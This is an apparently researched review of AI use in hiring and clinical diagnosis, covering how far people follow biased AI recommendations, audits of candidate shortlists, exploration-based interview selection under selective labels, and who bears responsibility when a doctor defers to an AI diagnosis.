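Brännström and colleagues call a process transparent to a person if that person can get answers to the questions that come with their role. A recruiter needs to know whether an applicant meets the criteria. The recruiter can answer this when humans run the whole process or when the AI handles only intake, but can answer it only partly when the meeting starts from the AI's ranking, and not at all for applicants below a cut-off. The same goes for the hiring manager who asks, "Can I take responsibility for this decision?"

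The all-human process had gaps too, because its meetings left so few records that HR could not reconstruct how a decision was made. The AI's stored scores would have let HR do this in part. But the tool sent some applicants' answers to outside human evaluators and did not show the recruiter which ones. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the developer had to disclose which applicants people had scored. The analysis examines who can know what, so it cannot show which design hires better people. One of the researchers co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment.

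Job seekers seem to care little whether AI makes suggestions or screens applicants before a human decides. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which they chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone, and 25.7 points more likely if a human decided after AI screening. Perhaps they did not realise that, when AI screening has a strict cut-off, AI alone rejects most applicants.

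### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Recruiters might at least correct the AI's mistakes among the applicants they do see. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people recruited online in the United States. They analyzed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations.

In each task, the participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Names and memberships suggested that two candidates were White and two others were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men and about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who did not choose him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

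Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. To set the moderate level, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking CVs. They also reversed those rates to create a bias in the other direction. When severely biased, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

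| AI's recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the AI was severely biased, people followed its choices about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

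These rates probably overstate how closely a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they had little time. Most were not experienced recruiters, although hiring experience did not help predict their choices. The researchers had reason to use a laboratory task, since the senior author, Aylin Caliskan, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible" in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Even if real recruiters follow bad advice less closely, an employer cannot count on them to notice a moderate bias, because each biased choice looks reasonable by itself.

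One possible remedy was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Some employers already use these tests in bias training. Participants who took one before screening chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. This evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The analysis also did not show that the test made people follow the AI less. It may have changed their choices whether or not they had AI advice.

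Distrusting the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. Perhaps they recognised only the bias that matched stereotypes.

### Recruiters who can search beyond the list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did not simply reproduce the AI's bias. For each vacancy, the AI recommends 100 candidates, and recruiters can use the list, ignore it or supplement it by searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It divides women's chance of being selected from the available CVs by men's, so 1 means parity.

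| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and could then search | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list partly corrected its imbalance when they chose from it, which brought the ratio to 0.79. The ratio was 0.88 among the additional candidates they found by searching, a step that a cut-off would have prevented.

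The list may not have caused the improvement. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at it, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they looked at it may have differed from the others. The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, not only those qualified for the job. Parity on that measure may not be the right target for every occupation.

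Several differences could explain the contrast with the American experiment. Jobindex's recruiters were professionals, they could look elsewhere for candidates, and the software hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The American participants saw names and had only five candidates. Neither study tested which of these differences matters, but where recruiters can search the whole pool, letting them do so seems an easy precaution.

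### Similar hiring rates, unequal shortlists

Applicants can also go unseen when a person runs the search. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. One of its analysts reads the vacancy, picks keywords and filters, and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue. The analyst then chooses a shortlist from the results, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. The agency cannot inspect how TalentClue matches or ranks people.

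In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) divided this process into seven stages and analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference, but the shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
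| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

Under a common American rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Women's selection rate fell below that level in jobs with middle salaries, in full-time jobs and among candidates aged 46 to 55. An audit of hires alone would have missed these gaps.

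Averaging across salaries is only part of the reason. The figures that showed parity were for hiring, but shortlisting also had an overall gap, which fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Something after the shortlist may have offset part of the gap, but the agency does not systematically collect data on that stage.

The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, so searches may have excluded older people. They may also never have registered, or somebody may have removed their records when preparing the data.

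The audit cannot establish that the agency discriminated. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records did not give a gender. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the software and the analysts. The agency did not keep the search terms, the profiles that each search left out or the analysts' reasons for rejecting people, so nobody can now check whether the excluded candidates were suitable.

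### Looking below the line

One remedy is to have recruiters score applicants before they see the ranking, so that they have their own opinion to compare with the AI's. The ranking saves little work, though, if they score all 500 applicants. If they score only the 20 above the line, they may be less anchored, but this does not help the other 480. None of these hiring studies tested whether it matters when recruiters see the ranking. The evidence from medicine is mixed, since the specialists who diagnosed first in the PULSE study followed the AI more closely.

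A Dutch platform for academic vacancies uses ranking software that Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) helped build and then audited in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*. A hiring committee labels a few CVs as relevant or not, and the software reorders the rest after each label. It flags a CV for a second look when the committee's label strongly conflicts with the software's score. The software has no cut-off and removes no applicants.

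Mohammadi and colleagues tested the software on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant. A committee reading in the software's order would find 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile, compared with 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order. The audit then showed that the strongest candidates had the longest CVs, so sorting by length also put them at the top. The researchers generated a new set of CVs of similar length and still got nearly the best possible reading order after 24 labels. No real committee took part in these tests. A committee saves time only if it stops reading early, which creates a new cutoff, though its members will have seen how good the last few CVs they read were.

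Another remedy is to read a random sample of the applicants below the line. In the example with 500 applicants, adding 20 of the 480 at random raises the highest possible chance of hiring the best applicant only from 60% to 61.7%. The sample is more useful for checking how well the ranking works. Suppose 5 of the 480 deserved an interview. One sample would include at least one of them about 19% of the time, but samples from 50 similar vacancies would include about ten such applicants in total. The employer could then estimate how many good applicants it was missing and move the line, though an employer that hires once every few years would have too few samples to do this.

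None of these studies tried such samples in real hiring. The prototype in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) comes closest. It shows recruiters a second table of candidates about whom the software is especially uncertain, and lets them adjust how many they see. Its developers tested how well the ranking held up when they added noise, but not whether recruiters made better hires.

Employers can also record a reason for each rejection. Galdón-Clavell recommends logging search terms and human decisions, and the municipality that Brännström and colleagues studied has started to log informal decisions. Neither study measured whether logging changes who gets hired. An applicant or an auditor can use a log to find a mistake, but the log alone does not put anyone back on the shortlist.

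An applicant who learns only that her total score was 61 and the cutoff was 70 has nothing to dispute. Asking the LLM to explain itself may not help, because Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. A more useful record would give the score on each criterion, the CV passage it was based on, and whether a person had looked at the application. If the software had overlooked her licence, for example, she could point to it.

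## Choosing whom to interview when past hires say little

An employer can estimate how many good applicants it is missing by interviewing a random sample of those below the cut-off. It could learn more from the same number of interviews by choosing the applicants it knows least about.

Employers can see how well somebody does in the job only if they hired that person. This is called the selective labels problem, because in machine learning a label is the known outcome that a model learns to predict. An employer's earlier choices therefore determine what a model can learn. D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. Lenders have the same problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests on approved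 borrowers misstate how accurate and fair a credit model would be for everyone who applies.

Some developers avoid the problem by training a model to predict whom recruiters chose to interview. Others count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends recording those people's outcomes as missing.

### How a model stays ignorant

An early draft of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2021) gives a small example. Suppose that 20% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B would get the job if interviewed, and that an interview is worth its cost only if the chance is above 30%. The firm should interview only group B, but it does not know these rates. It has records of three people: two from group A, one of whom succeeded, and one from group B, who failed.

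A model fitted to these records estimates a 50% chance of success for group A and 0% for group B, so the firm interviews only group A. As results come in, the estimate for group A falls towards 20%. Once it drops below 30%, the model recommends interviewing nobody. The estimate for group B stays at 0% because the firm never interviews anyone else from that group.

Retraining on new hires can strengthen a bad rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is trained only on outcomes for people it accepted, all of whom succeed. Each retraining then favours the most extreme version of the rule.

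Missing data about a group can work in its favor. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), by Rambachan and Roth, considers a manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard. The few who get hired are unusually good, so a model trained on them may overestimate Black applicants in general and recommend more of them.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

An employer that always picks the applicants with the best estimates is exploiting what it knows. One that picks unfamiliar applicants to find out more is exploring. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule does some of each by ranking applicants on

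score = estimated chance of success + k × standard error of the estimate.

The standard error measures how far off the estimate is likely to be, and k is the weight the employer gives to exploring. Suppose Nina has an estimated 10% chance of being hired if interviewed, with a standard error of 1 point, because the firm has interviewed many people like her. Paul has an estimated 8% chance, with a standard error of 4 points. If k is 0, Nina ranks higher. If k is 1, Nina scores 11 and Paul scores 12, so he gets the interview. Paul ranks higher whenever k is above two-thirds.

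The bonus shrinks as the firm interviews more people like Paul. Standard errors fall roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting Paul's from 4 points to 1 takes about 16 times as many cases. If the estimate is still 8% by then, people like Paul score 9 and rank below Nina again. If it has risen to 13%, the firm has found good applicants it would otherwise have kept rejecting.

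### Three rules at one firm

In the latest version of *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the rule on records from a large American company that recruits business analysts, financial analysts and data scientists. The records cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. About 200 people applied for each opening. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the application alone, and about 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire. Interviews took skilled employees away from other work, so the researchers counted an interview as a success if the applicant received and accepted an offer.

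Between them, the two versions of the paper compare three models with the recruiters. All three started from the outcomes of the 2,617 people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017.

- The fixed model never learned anything further.
- The updated model added new interview outcomes after every 100 applicants and always chose those with the highest estimated chance of success.
- The UCB model updated in the same way but added the bonus, with k set at 1.96. The bonus was larger for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics were unusual in the past data.

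Each model then selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, from the 39,947 who applied from January 2018 onwards. The table gives the results from the 2025 version, which leaves out the fixed model.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share who would be hired | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9% | 34% |
| Updated model | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| UCB model | 27% | 24% | 38% |

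About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters, the updated model cut their share of interviews by more than half, and the UCB model more than doubled it. If the estimates are right, the firm could have made the same number of hires with fewer than half the interviews by using either model. The UCB model's hiring rate was slightly lower than the updated model's, perhaps because it explores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

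In the 2021 draft, Li and colleagues estimated a hiring rate of 24% for the fixed model, compared with 35% for the updated model and 33% for the UCB model. Fewer than 3% of the applicants the fixed model chose were Black or Hispanic. Li and colleagues say commercial vendors use this fixed approach most often.

### Estimating interviews that never happened

The recruiters' 10% is a count of real outcomes, but the models' figures are estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models selected.

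The researchers first looked only at people the firm interviewed. They ranked these people by each model's score and by a score that predicted the recruiters' preferences, then compared the top halves. Of the people only the UCB model favoured, 17% got the job, compared with 6% of those only the recruiters' score favoured. The comparison uses real outcomes but leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, and recruiters may have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants.

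To include those people, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewees who resembled them. Suppose a model picks 100 applicants with common backgrounds and 100 with unusual ones. Recruiters interviewed 50 of the first hundred, and 10 got the job. They interviewed only 5 of the second hundred, and 2 got the job. Each interviewee with a common background then stands for 2 applicants, and each with an unusual background stands for 20. The estimated hiring rate is

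(10 × 2 + 2 × 20) / 200 = 30%.

One more success among the five would raise it to 40%. The method is therefore least reliable for the unfamiliar applicants the UCB rule is meant to find.

It also assumes that the five were typical of the hundred. If recruiters noticed something promising about them that is missing from the data, the estimate is too high. Recruiters had less opportunity to do this than at most firms, because they never met applicants and saw mainly standardised fields. They did see some details that the models lacked, such as which university a person attended rather than only its rank.

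The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants the strict ones passed should have done better in interviews, but they did not. This is reassuring evidence that recruiters could not, on average, spot hidden quality, but it is weaker evidence about the few unusual applicants who carry the most weight.

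The researchers also used the random assignment to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among those with UCB scores in the top half, an estimated 8.5% got the job, compared with 6.3% in the bottom half. This gap is in the direction the model predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. We would expect it to be smaller than the gap in the main results, because it compares two halves of the group, whereas the model would interview only about the top twentieth of applicants. The models' advantage is still probably real, but its size is much less certain than the table suggests.

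Many employers could not make even these estimates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the people deciding have information that is not in the records, and for these it can generally give only a range of possible results. This would apply to a firm whose recruiters phone applicants or read cover letters.

### People still interview, choose and define success

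All three models choose only whom to interview. At this firm, employees then gave applicants a practical business or statistics problem and held further interviews with those who did well. The hiring team graded each person on technical skills, communication and cultural fit, and voted on whether to make an offer.

The models also learn from those votes. If the interviewers undervalue people with unusual careers, interviewing more such people will teach the models to undervalue them too. Exploration can make up for missing information, but it can't correct prejudice in the interviewers who supply that information. Li and colleagues accept this limit and present their results as a test of whether models can improve hiring by the firm's own standards.

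The firm had little data on job performance, with ratings for only 180 of the people it hired and promotion records for 233. Hires whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating. Hires with high UCB scores were more likely to be promoted, but not clearly more likely to get the top rating. There is no evidence in these small samples that recruiters passed over people who were easier to hire in order to find better workers, but the samples are not enough to establish that the UCB model found better workers either.

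An employer could train the model on hires' performance after a year instead of on offers. Performance is closer to what the employer wants, but the employer would have about a tenth as many outcomes and would wait much longer for each.

People also have to choose k. The prototype in *Humble AI in the real-world* gives recruiters a similar choice. Its developers showed it to 30 recruiters, HR specialists and policy makers. One participant warned that putting uncertain candidates in a separate list could make the software's uncertainty look like a fault in the candidate. The developers may merge the two lists.

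### Little evidence of learning so far

The main argument for exploring is that it improves later decisions, but in the firm's records neither the updated model nor the UCB model visibly learned over the 16 months. This may be partly because they could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed. For example, if the UCB model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it got 5 outcomes to learn from.

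Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations, which Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) describe in full in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper. They gradually raised one group's chance of success until everyone in it would get the job. When that group was Black applicants, the UCB model shifted towards them much sooner than the updated model. When it was White or Asian applicants, the updated model also shifted quickly, because it was already choosing many of them. Such an extreme change is unlikely in practice, so the simulations show how the rule works but not how much a firm would gain.

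No one appears to have published a replication of the study or tried the rule in live hiring. Li and colleagues found no reports in industry surveys of firms using it. Related research also relies on simulation. In *Making the Cut* (2019), Schumann, Lang and colleagues used data from an American graduate programme to simulate how to divide a budget between CV screening, phone interviews and visits. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) compared learning on the job with interviews and 90-day work trials, using 250 computer-generated cases.

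### Employers with few vacancies

Exploring uses some interview places now to gather information that improves later hiring. An employer that fills a post once in ten years would give up those places and might never benefit from what it learned.

It would also have too little data to use the rule well. In the simplest case, an estimate is the success rate among similar past interviewees. Nina's 10%, with a standard error of 1 point, would then require about 900 of them, and Paul's 8%, with a standard error of 4 points, would require about 46. With five past interviews, nearly every applicant's standard error would be so large that the ranking would depend mostly on the choice of k.

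Even if small employers pool their records, they might still know too little about some groups of applicants. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a market in which each firm hires one worker and all firms share their data. No firm is prejudiced, and each hires the worker it expects to perform best. If the early data happen to make firms underestimate a minority group, they rarely hire from it again, so the mistake can last indefinitely. No single firm has a reason to take a chance on a worker from an unfamiliar group, because the information would mostly help other firms.

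Komiyama and Noda propose a temporary subsidy that steers firms towards the choices they would make under the UCB rule and ends once there are enough data. They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist. This gives undervalued applicants a chance to correct the estimate, but it can also keep skilled majority applicants from being hired, so Komiyama and Noda see a better case for using the rule temporarily.

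### Is it fair to interview someone for information?

Under the UCB rule, Nina loses an interview to someone with a lower estimated chance of success. She could reasonably complain that the employer passed her over to gain information that will benefit it and later applicants.

The employer could reply that it does not know Nina is the better applicant, since the 2-point gap is smaller than the error in Paul's estimate. Ranking by the estimate alone also disadvantages people like Paul, because the firm has interviewed so few of them before. This defence seems good when the estimates are close and k is small, but weaker when k is large. With k at 5, an applicant with an estimated chance of 0% and an error of 4 points would score 20, against Nina's 15. That applicant might spend hours preparing for an interview that the firm expects to be useful only as data. An employer could prevent this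 by requiring a minimum estimated chance before adding the bonus.

The bonus also favors unusual applicants, who are not necessarily disadvantaged. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model's data, the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen fell from 24% to 14%. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, although Asian applicants were already the majority. Without information on race, the model gave Asian applicants larger bonuses for their less common schools and careers. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

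When the researchers added a quota that made the updated model choose people from each group in proportion to the group's share of applicants, the estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%, the same as the recruiters'. They think this was because applications arrived continuously, so the quota required a set number from each group in every round, however strong that round's applicants were.

Selective labels also make it harder for employers to check whether any of these rules is fair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that comparing outcomes only among accepted people can mislead employers about how a rule treats everyone. An employer can still compare how often each group gets an interview, because that doesn't require knowing how anyone would have performed.

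## Who is responsible for a joint diagnosis: arguments and experiments

If an employer interviews Paul instead of Nina, she can complain to the employer, which chose the rule. It is harder to say who should answer for a joint diagnosis that goes wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) gives an example. A radiologist thinks a tumour on a patient's X-ray may be malignant. An AI with a better record than his is highly confident that the tumour is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment starts too late, and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have kept to his correct opinion.

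### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers think that people are responsible for an action only if they meet two conditions, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) traces to Aristotle. They must have had control over the action, unless they lost control through recklessness. They must also have understood the action and its likely consequences, unless they were ignorant through negligence.

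The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. As Lang and colleagues summarise his argument, people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. Sometimes nobody can control and predict a learning machine well enough, so nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

In the radiologist's case, three parties had some control and some knowledge.

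| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Whether to recommend a biopsy | That the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong |
| Hospital | Whether to buy the AI and how staff used it | How often the AI was wrong about the hospital's own patients |
| Developer | How to train, test and update the AI | Which kinds of patient the AI did badly on in tests |

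None of them could have known that the AI was wrong about this patient. The radiologist had the most direct control, so the case for a responsibility gap depends mainly on whether his ignorance excuses him. Lang and colleagues think it does, because he knew that the AI was more accurate and could not find out why it disagreed with him.

That explains why he should have believed the AI, but he also had to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements like this one. The tumour is then probably benign, but a 10% chance of cancer may be enough to justify a biopsy, and a radiologist who skipped it could be to blame. If the AI is right in 999 of every 1,000, skipping the biopsy looks reasonable and he has a good excuse. So the example leaves a gap only if the AI's record was good enough to make deferring to it sensible.

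Some philosophers deny that there is a gap even then. They argue that if doctors generally accept a well-tested AI as part of good care, nobody did anything wrong, just as nobody is to blame for a rare allergic reaction to a drug. Others, such as Ezio Di Nucci, argue that people who delegate a task stay responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist weighed the AI's opinion against his own rather than simply handing over the task, and that it seems odd to give him all the blame because he collaborated.

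The comparison with a drug reaction seems stronger when the question is about blame, because doctors made blameless mistakes long before AI. But the comparison does not settle who should explain the death to the family, compensate them and try to prevent another. The main proposals for closing the gap are more useful as answers to these questions than as answers about blame.

### When a doctor may rely on the AI

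In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that an AI cannot itself be responsible, because it is not aware of its choices as its own. They propose a "principle of confidence" for the people who use it. Under this principle, people in a shared activity such as driving or surgery may normally trust each other to take proper care. A driver may assume that other cars will stop at a red light, but must brake on seeing one that clearly will not.

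A doctor could likewise rely on a certified AI without constantly checking it, and would not be to blame for a mistake that showed no sign of being one. The doctor would have a duty to contradict the AI if there were clear signs of error, for example if it was being used for something its makers never tested it for, or if its output differed sharply from what the doctor was used to. A doctor who ignores such signs is responsible for the risk of relying on the tool.

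This is fairer than making the doctor answer for everything, but it is hard to apply to the radiologist. His only sign of error was his own reading of the X-ray. If that was enough to create the duty, doctors would have to contradict the AI whenever they disagreed with it, and it could never correct them. If it was not enough, he was entitled to defer to the AI, and the gap in responsibility remains.

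Verdicchio and Perin are stricter about opaque systems, whose reasoning a doctor cannot follow. They think relying on one is imprudent and the doctor should reach a diagnosis independently, even if nothing seems wrong. This would have saved the patient in the example, but other patients would have lost the benefit of the AI when it was right and the radiologist was wrong. CheXpert and GPT-4 are both opaque, so for systems like these the stricter standard would largely replace the general one.

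They also acknowledge that a doctor may have to check an output carefully to notice that something is wrong with it, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save, and that the principle assumes the AI is normally reliable. That assumption may be premature, and often will be for a rare disease.

Doctors may also become less able to notice errors. In *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the medical student Anna-Katharina Große recalls a cardiologist's remark that her generation might be among the last to learn properly how to listen to a heart. A doctor who never learned this could not tell that an AI stethoscope had missed a murmur. That ignorance would excuse the doctor, but it would also be the foreseeable result of how medical schools chose to train doctors.

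### The case for including developers

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that the usual arrangement is unjust to doctors. Developers say that their software only informs a decision and that the doctor makes it. The doctor then becomes a "moral crumple zone", who bears the consequences of an error and protects the company. Companies sell the software because it can find things that doctors cannot, yet they expect doctors to find its mistakes. Doctors are at fault if they follow a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one, but they may have no way to tell which is which.

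Smith and colleagues test the developer's responsibility by asking whether it acted voluntarily and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. No one forces a company to sell diagnostic software, but a doctor may feel pressured to use it by the hospital that bought it, an insurer and the patient. The company can also foresee that its software will sometimes be wrong and that some doctors will not notice. Warning doctors to be careful therefore removes only part of the company's responsibility.

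One example is a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death because hospitals in the data sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Nobody deployed the model, but if a company had, the company could have shared the blame with a doctor who followed the model without question.

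The asthma case is a good argument for blaming a developer, because the developer could have found the error by asking a doctor to look at what the model had learned. The radiologist's case is less clear. A developer can foresee that an AI will miss some tumours without foreseeing that it will miss this one, just as the manufacturer of a good drug knows that it will harm a few patients. A developer that tested the AI thoroughly and reported its error rate honestly seems no more to blame than the radiologist. Smith and colleagues partly accept this, since they say a company that takes its duty seriously may protect itself against blame for harms it foresaw.

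They do establish that developers have duties to patients, and that a contract which leaves every error to the doctor is unfair. They want developers, doctors and hospitals to agree on criteria for sharing responsibility before anyone uses the software. Insurance that pools the risk could then pay for some of the harm. They also call for doctors outside the company to test the software first, which would help catch errors like the one about asthma.

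### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

Many people can contribute to one missed diagnosis. Verdicchio and Perin list the possible causes when a clinician uses software that looks for malformations in brain scans. The scanner may have a fault, or the program that cleans up the image may have removed the abnormality. The standard brain used for comparison may hide it, the researchers may have measured the wrong features, or the classifier may have a bug. The clinician may also have overruled a correct result. With a neural network, the cause could be the settings its developers chose or a lack of similar patients in the training data.

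In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where several people could be responsible and it is unclear who is. The term comes from social psychology, where it describes how each of many witnesses to an emergency may feel too little responsibility to act. Bleher and Braun argue that a responsibility gap results when an institution manages diffusion badly, so a hospital can prevent one by deciding who has which duties.

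Bleher and Braun recommend that developers build in ways to monitor and control the software, and that patients and clinicians help design it and decide how to use it. They also recommend that hospitals plan for errors, with a place to take complaints, support for the people affected and perhaps a shared fund for compensation. They do not say who should have which duty, because they expect the answer to vary between hospitals and to change with the technology.

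Lang and colleagues would have the hospital and its staff explain the AI's recommendations to patients and answer for harm that has already happened. The developer would try to anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. None of them needs to be at fault to have these duties. The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty to the patient.

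Lang and colleagues recognise that an apology like this could invite a lawsuit, but they answer that doctors who use a more accurate tool should make fewer errors to be sued over. That may not reassure an individual doctor, and a company has even less reason to apologise voluntarily. A written agreement made before the hospital starts using the AI therefore seems more dependable than goodwill afterwards. It could name the person who tells the family, the team that reviews every missed tumour and the manager who can switch the software off.

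However, whoever is given a duty also needs the information, time and authority to carry it out. If a hospital simply required radiologists to catch the AI's errors, it would formalize their role as a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. Similarly, the developer can correct an error only if the hospital reports it.

### Asking a second doctor when the AI disagrees

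Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a rule for when the radiologist saw the AI's diagnosis. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a second opinion. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see what evidence is missing. An AI may be just as accurate, but it cannot defend its conclusion in this way. The doctor in charge then has to accept a diagnosis they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it.

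Under Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", the doctor diagnoses first and then consults the AI. If the AI agrees, the doctor needs to do nothing more. If its answer differs too much, the doctor has to ask another doctor. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they note that doctors may be tempted to look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to it, and they suggest software that responds only after the doctor has given a diagnosis.

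This rule would have given the patient another chance, but it would have required one more reading. It resembles the hybrid confirmation tree that Zöller and colleagues mention, so there is some evidence that it would make diagnoses more accurate. Its weakness is that it treats agreement as safe. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand object that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so a doctor who agrees with the AI should also have to justify the diagnosis.

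Suppose that among 100 patients with tumours, the doctor misses 10 and the AI misses 8, including 4 that both miss. They disagree about 10 patients, and a second doctor reviews those cases. Even if the second doctor is always right, the 4 tumours that both missed go undetected. If the doctor and the AI made more of the same mistakes, this review would catch fewer tumours.

Lang and colleagues doubt that the rule will last. If the AI is much more accurate than doctors, a second doctor may repeat the first one's mistake. But this objection is weaker when one possible error is so much more harmful than the other. In the example, two radiologists who both suspected cancer would have had good reason to order a biopsy, even if the AI was still more likely to be right.

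A second doctor is less useful when the disagreement is about treatment. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. Medical guidelines do not settle the matter, and the patient is worried about bleeding. The doctor and the AI may both be partly right, because the AI's option lowers the risk from the clot and the doctor's lowers the risk of a bleed. A second doctor would add another vote, but it is unclear which risk should take priority, and the patient's own view of the two risks probably matters more.

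### Telling physicians who is responsible

These arguments assume that assigning responsibility affects how carefully people work. Liu and Wu tested this in an online experiment with licensed physicians in China (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 2026). Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing exam and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could change their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

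Before starting, three of the four groups of physicians each read a different statement of how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. The fourth group was a control. One statement made the physician fully responsible, and another divided responsibility equally. In the third condition, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", physicians saw reminders of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

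| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and developers equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The group with reminders did 12.5 percentage points better than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no clear difference, perhaps because physicians in the control group already assumed they were responsible. Equal sharing may have reduced accuracy, but the 9.6-point gap from the control group could be due to chance.

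Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility equally may leave some of the thinking to the AI, and that a well-timed reminder makes them check. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The reminder may also have worked just by prompting people to look again. A group with reminders that did not mention responsibility would help separate the two explanations.

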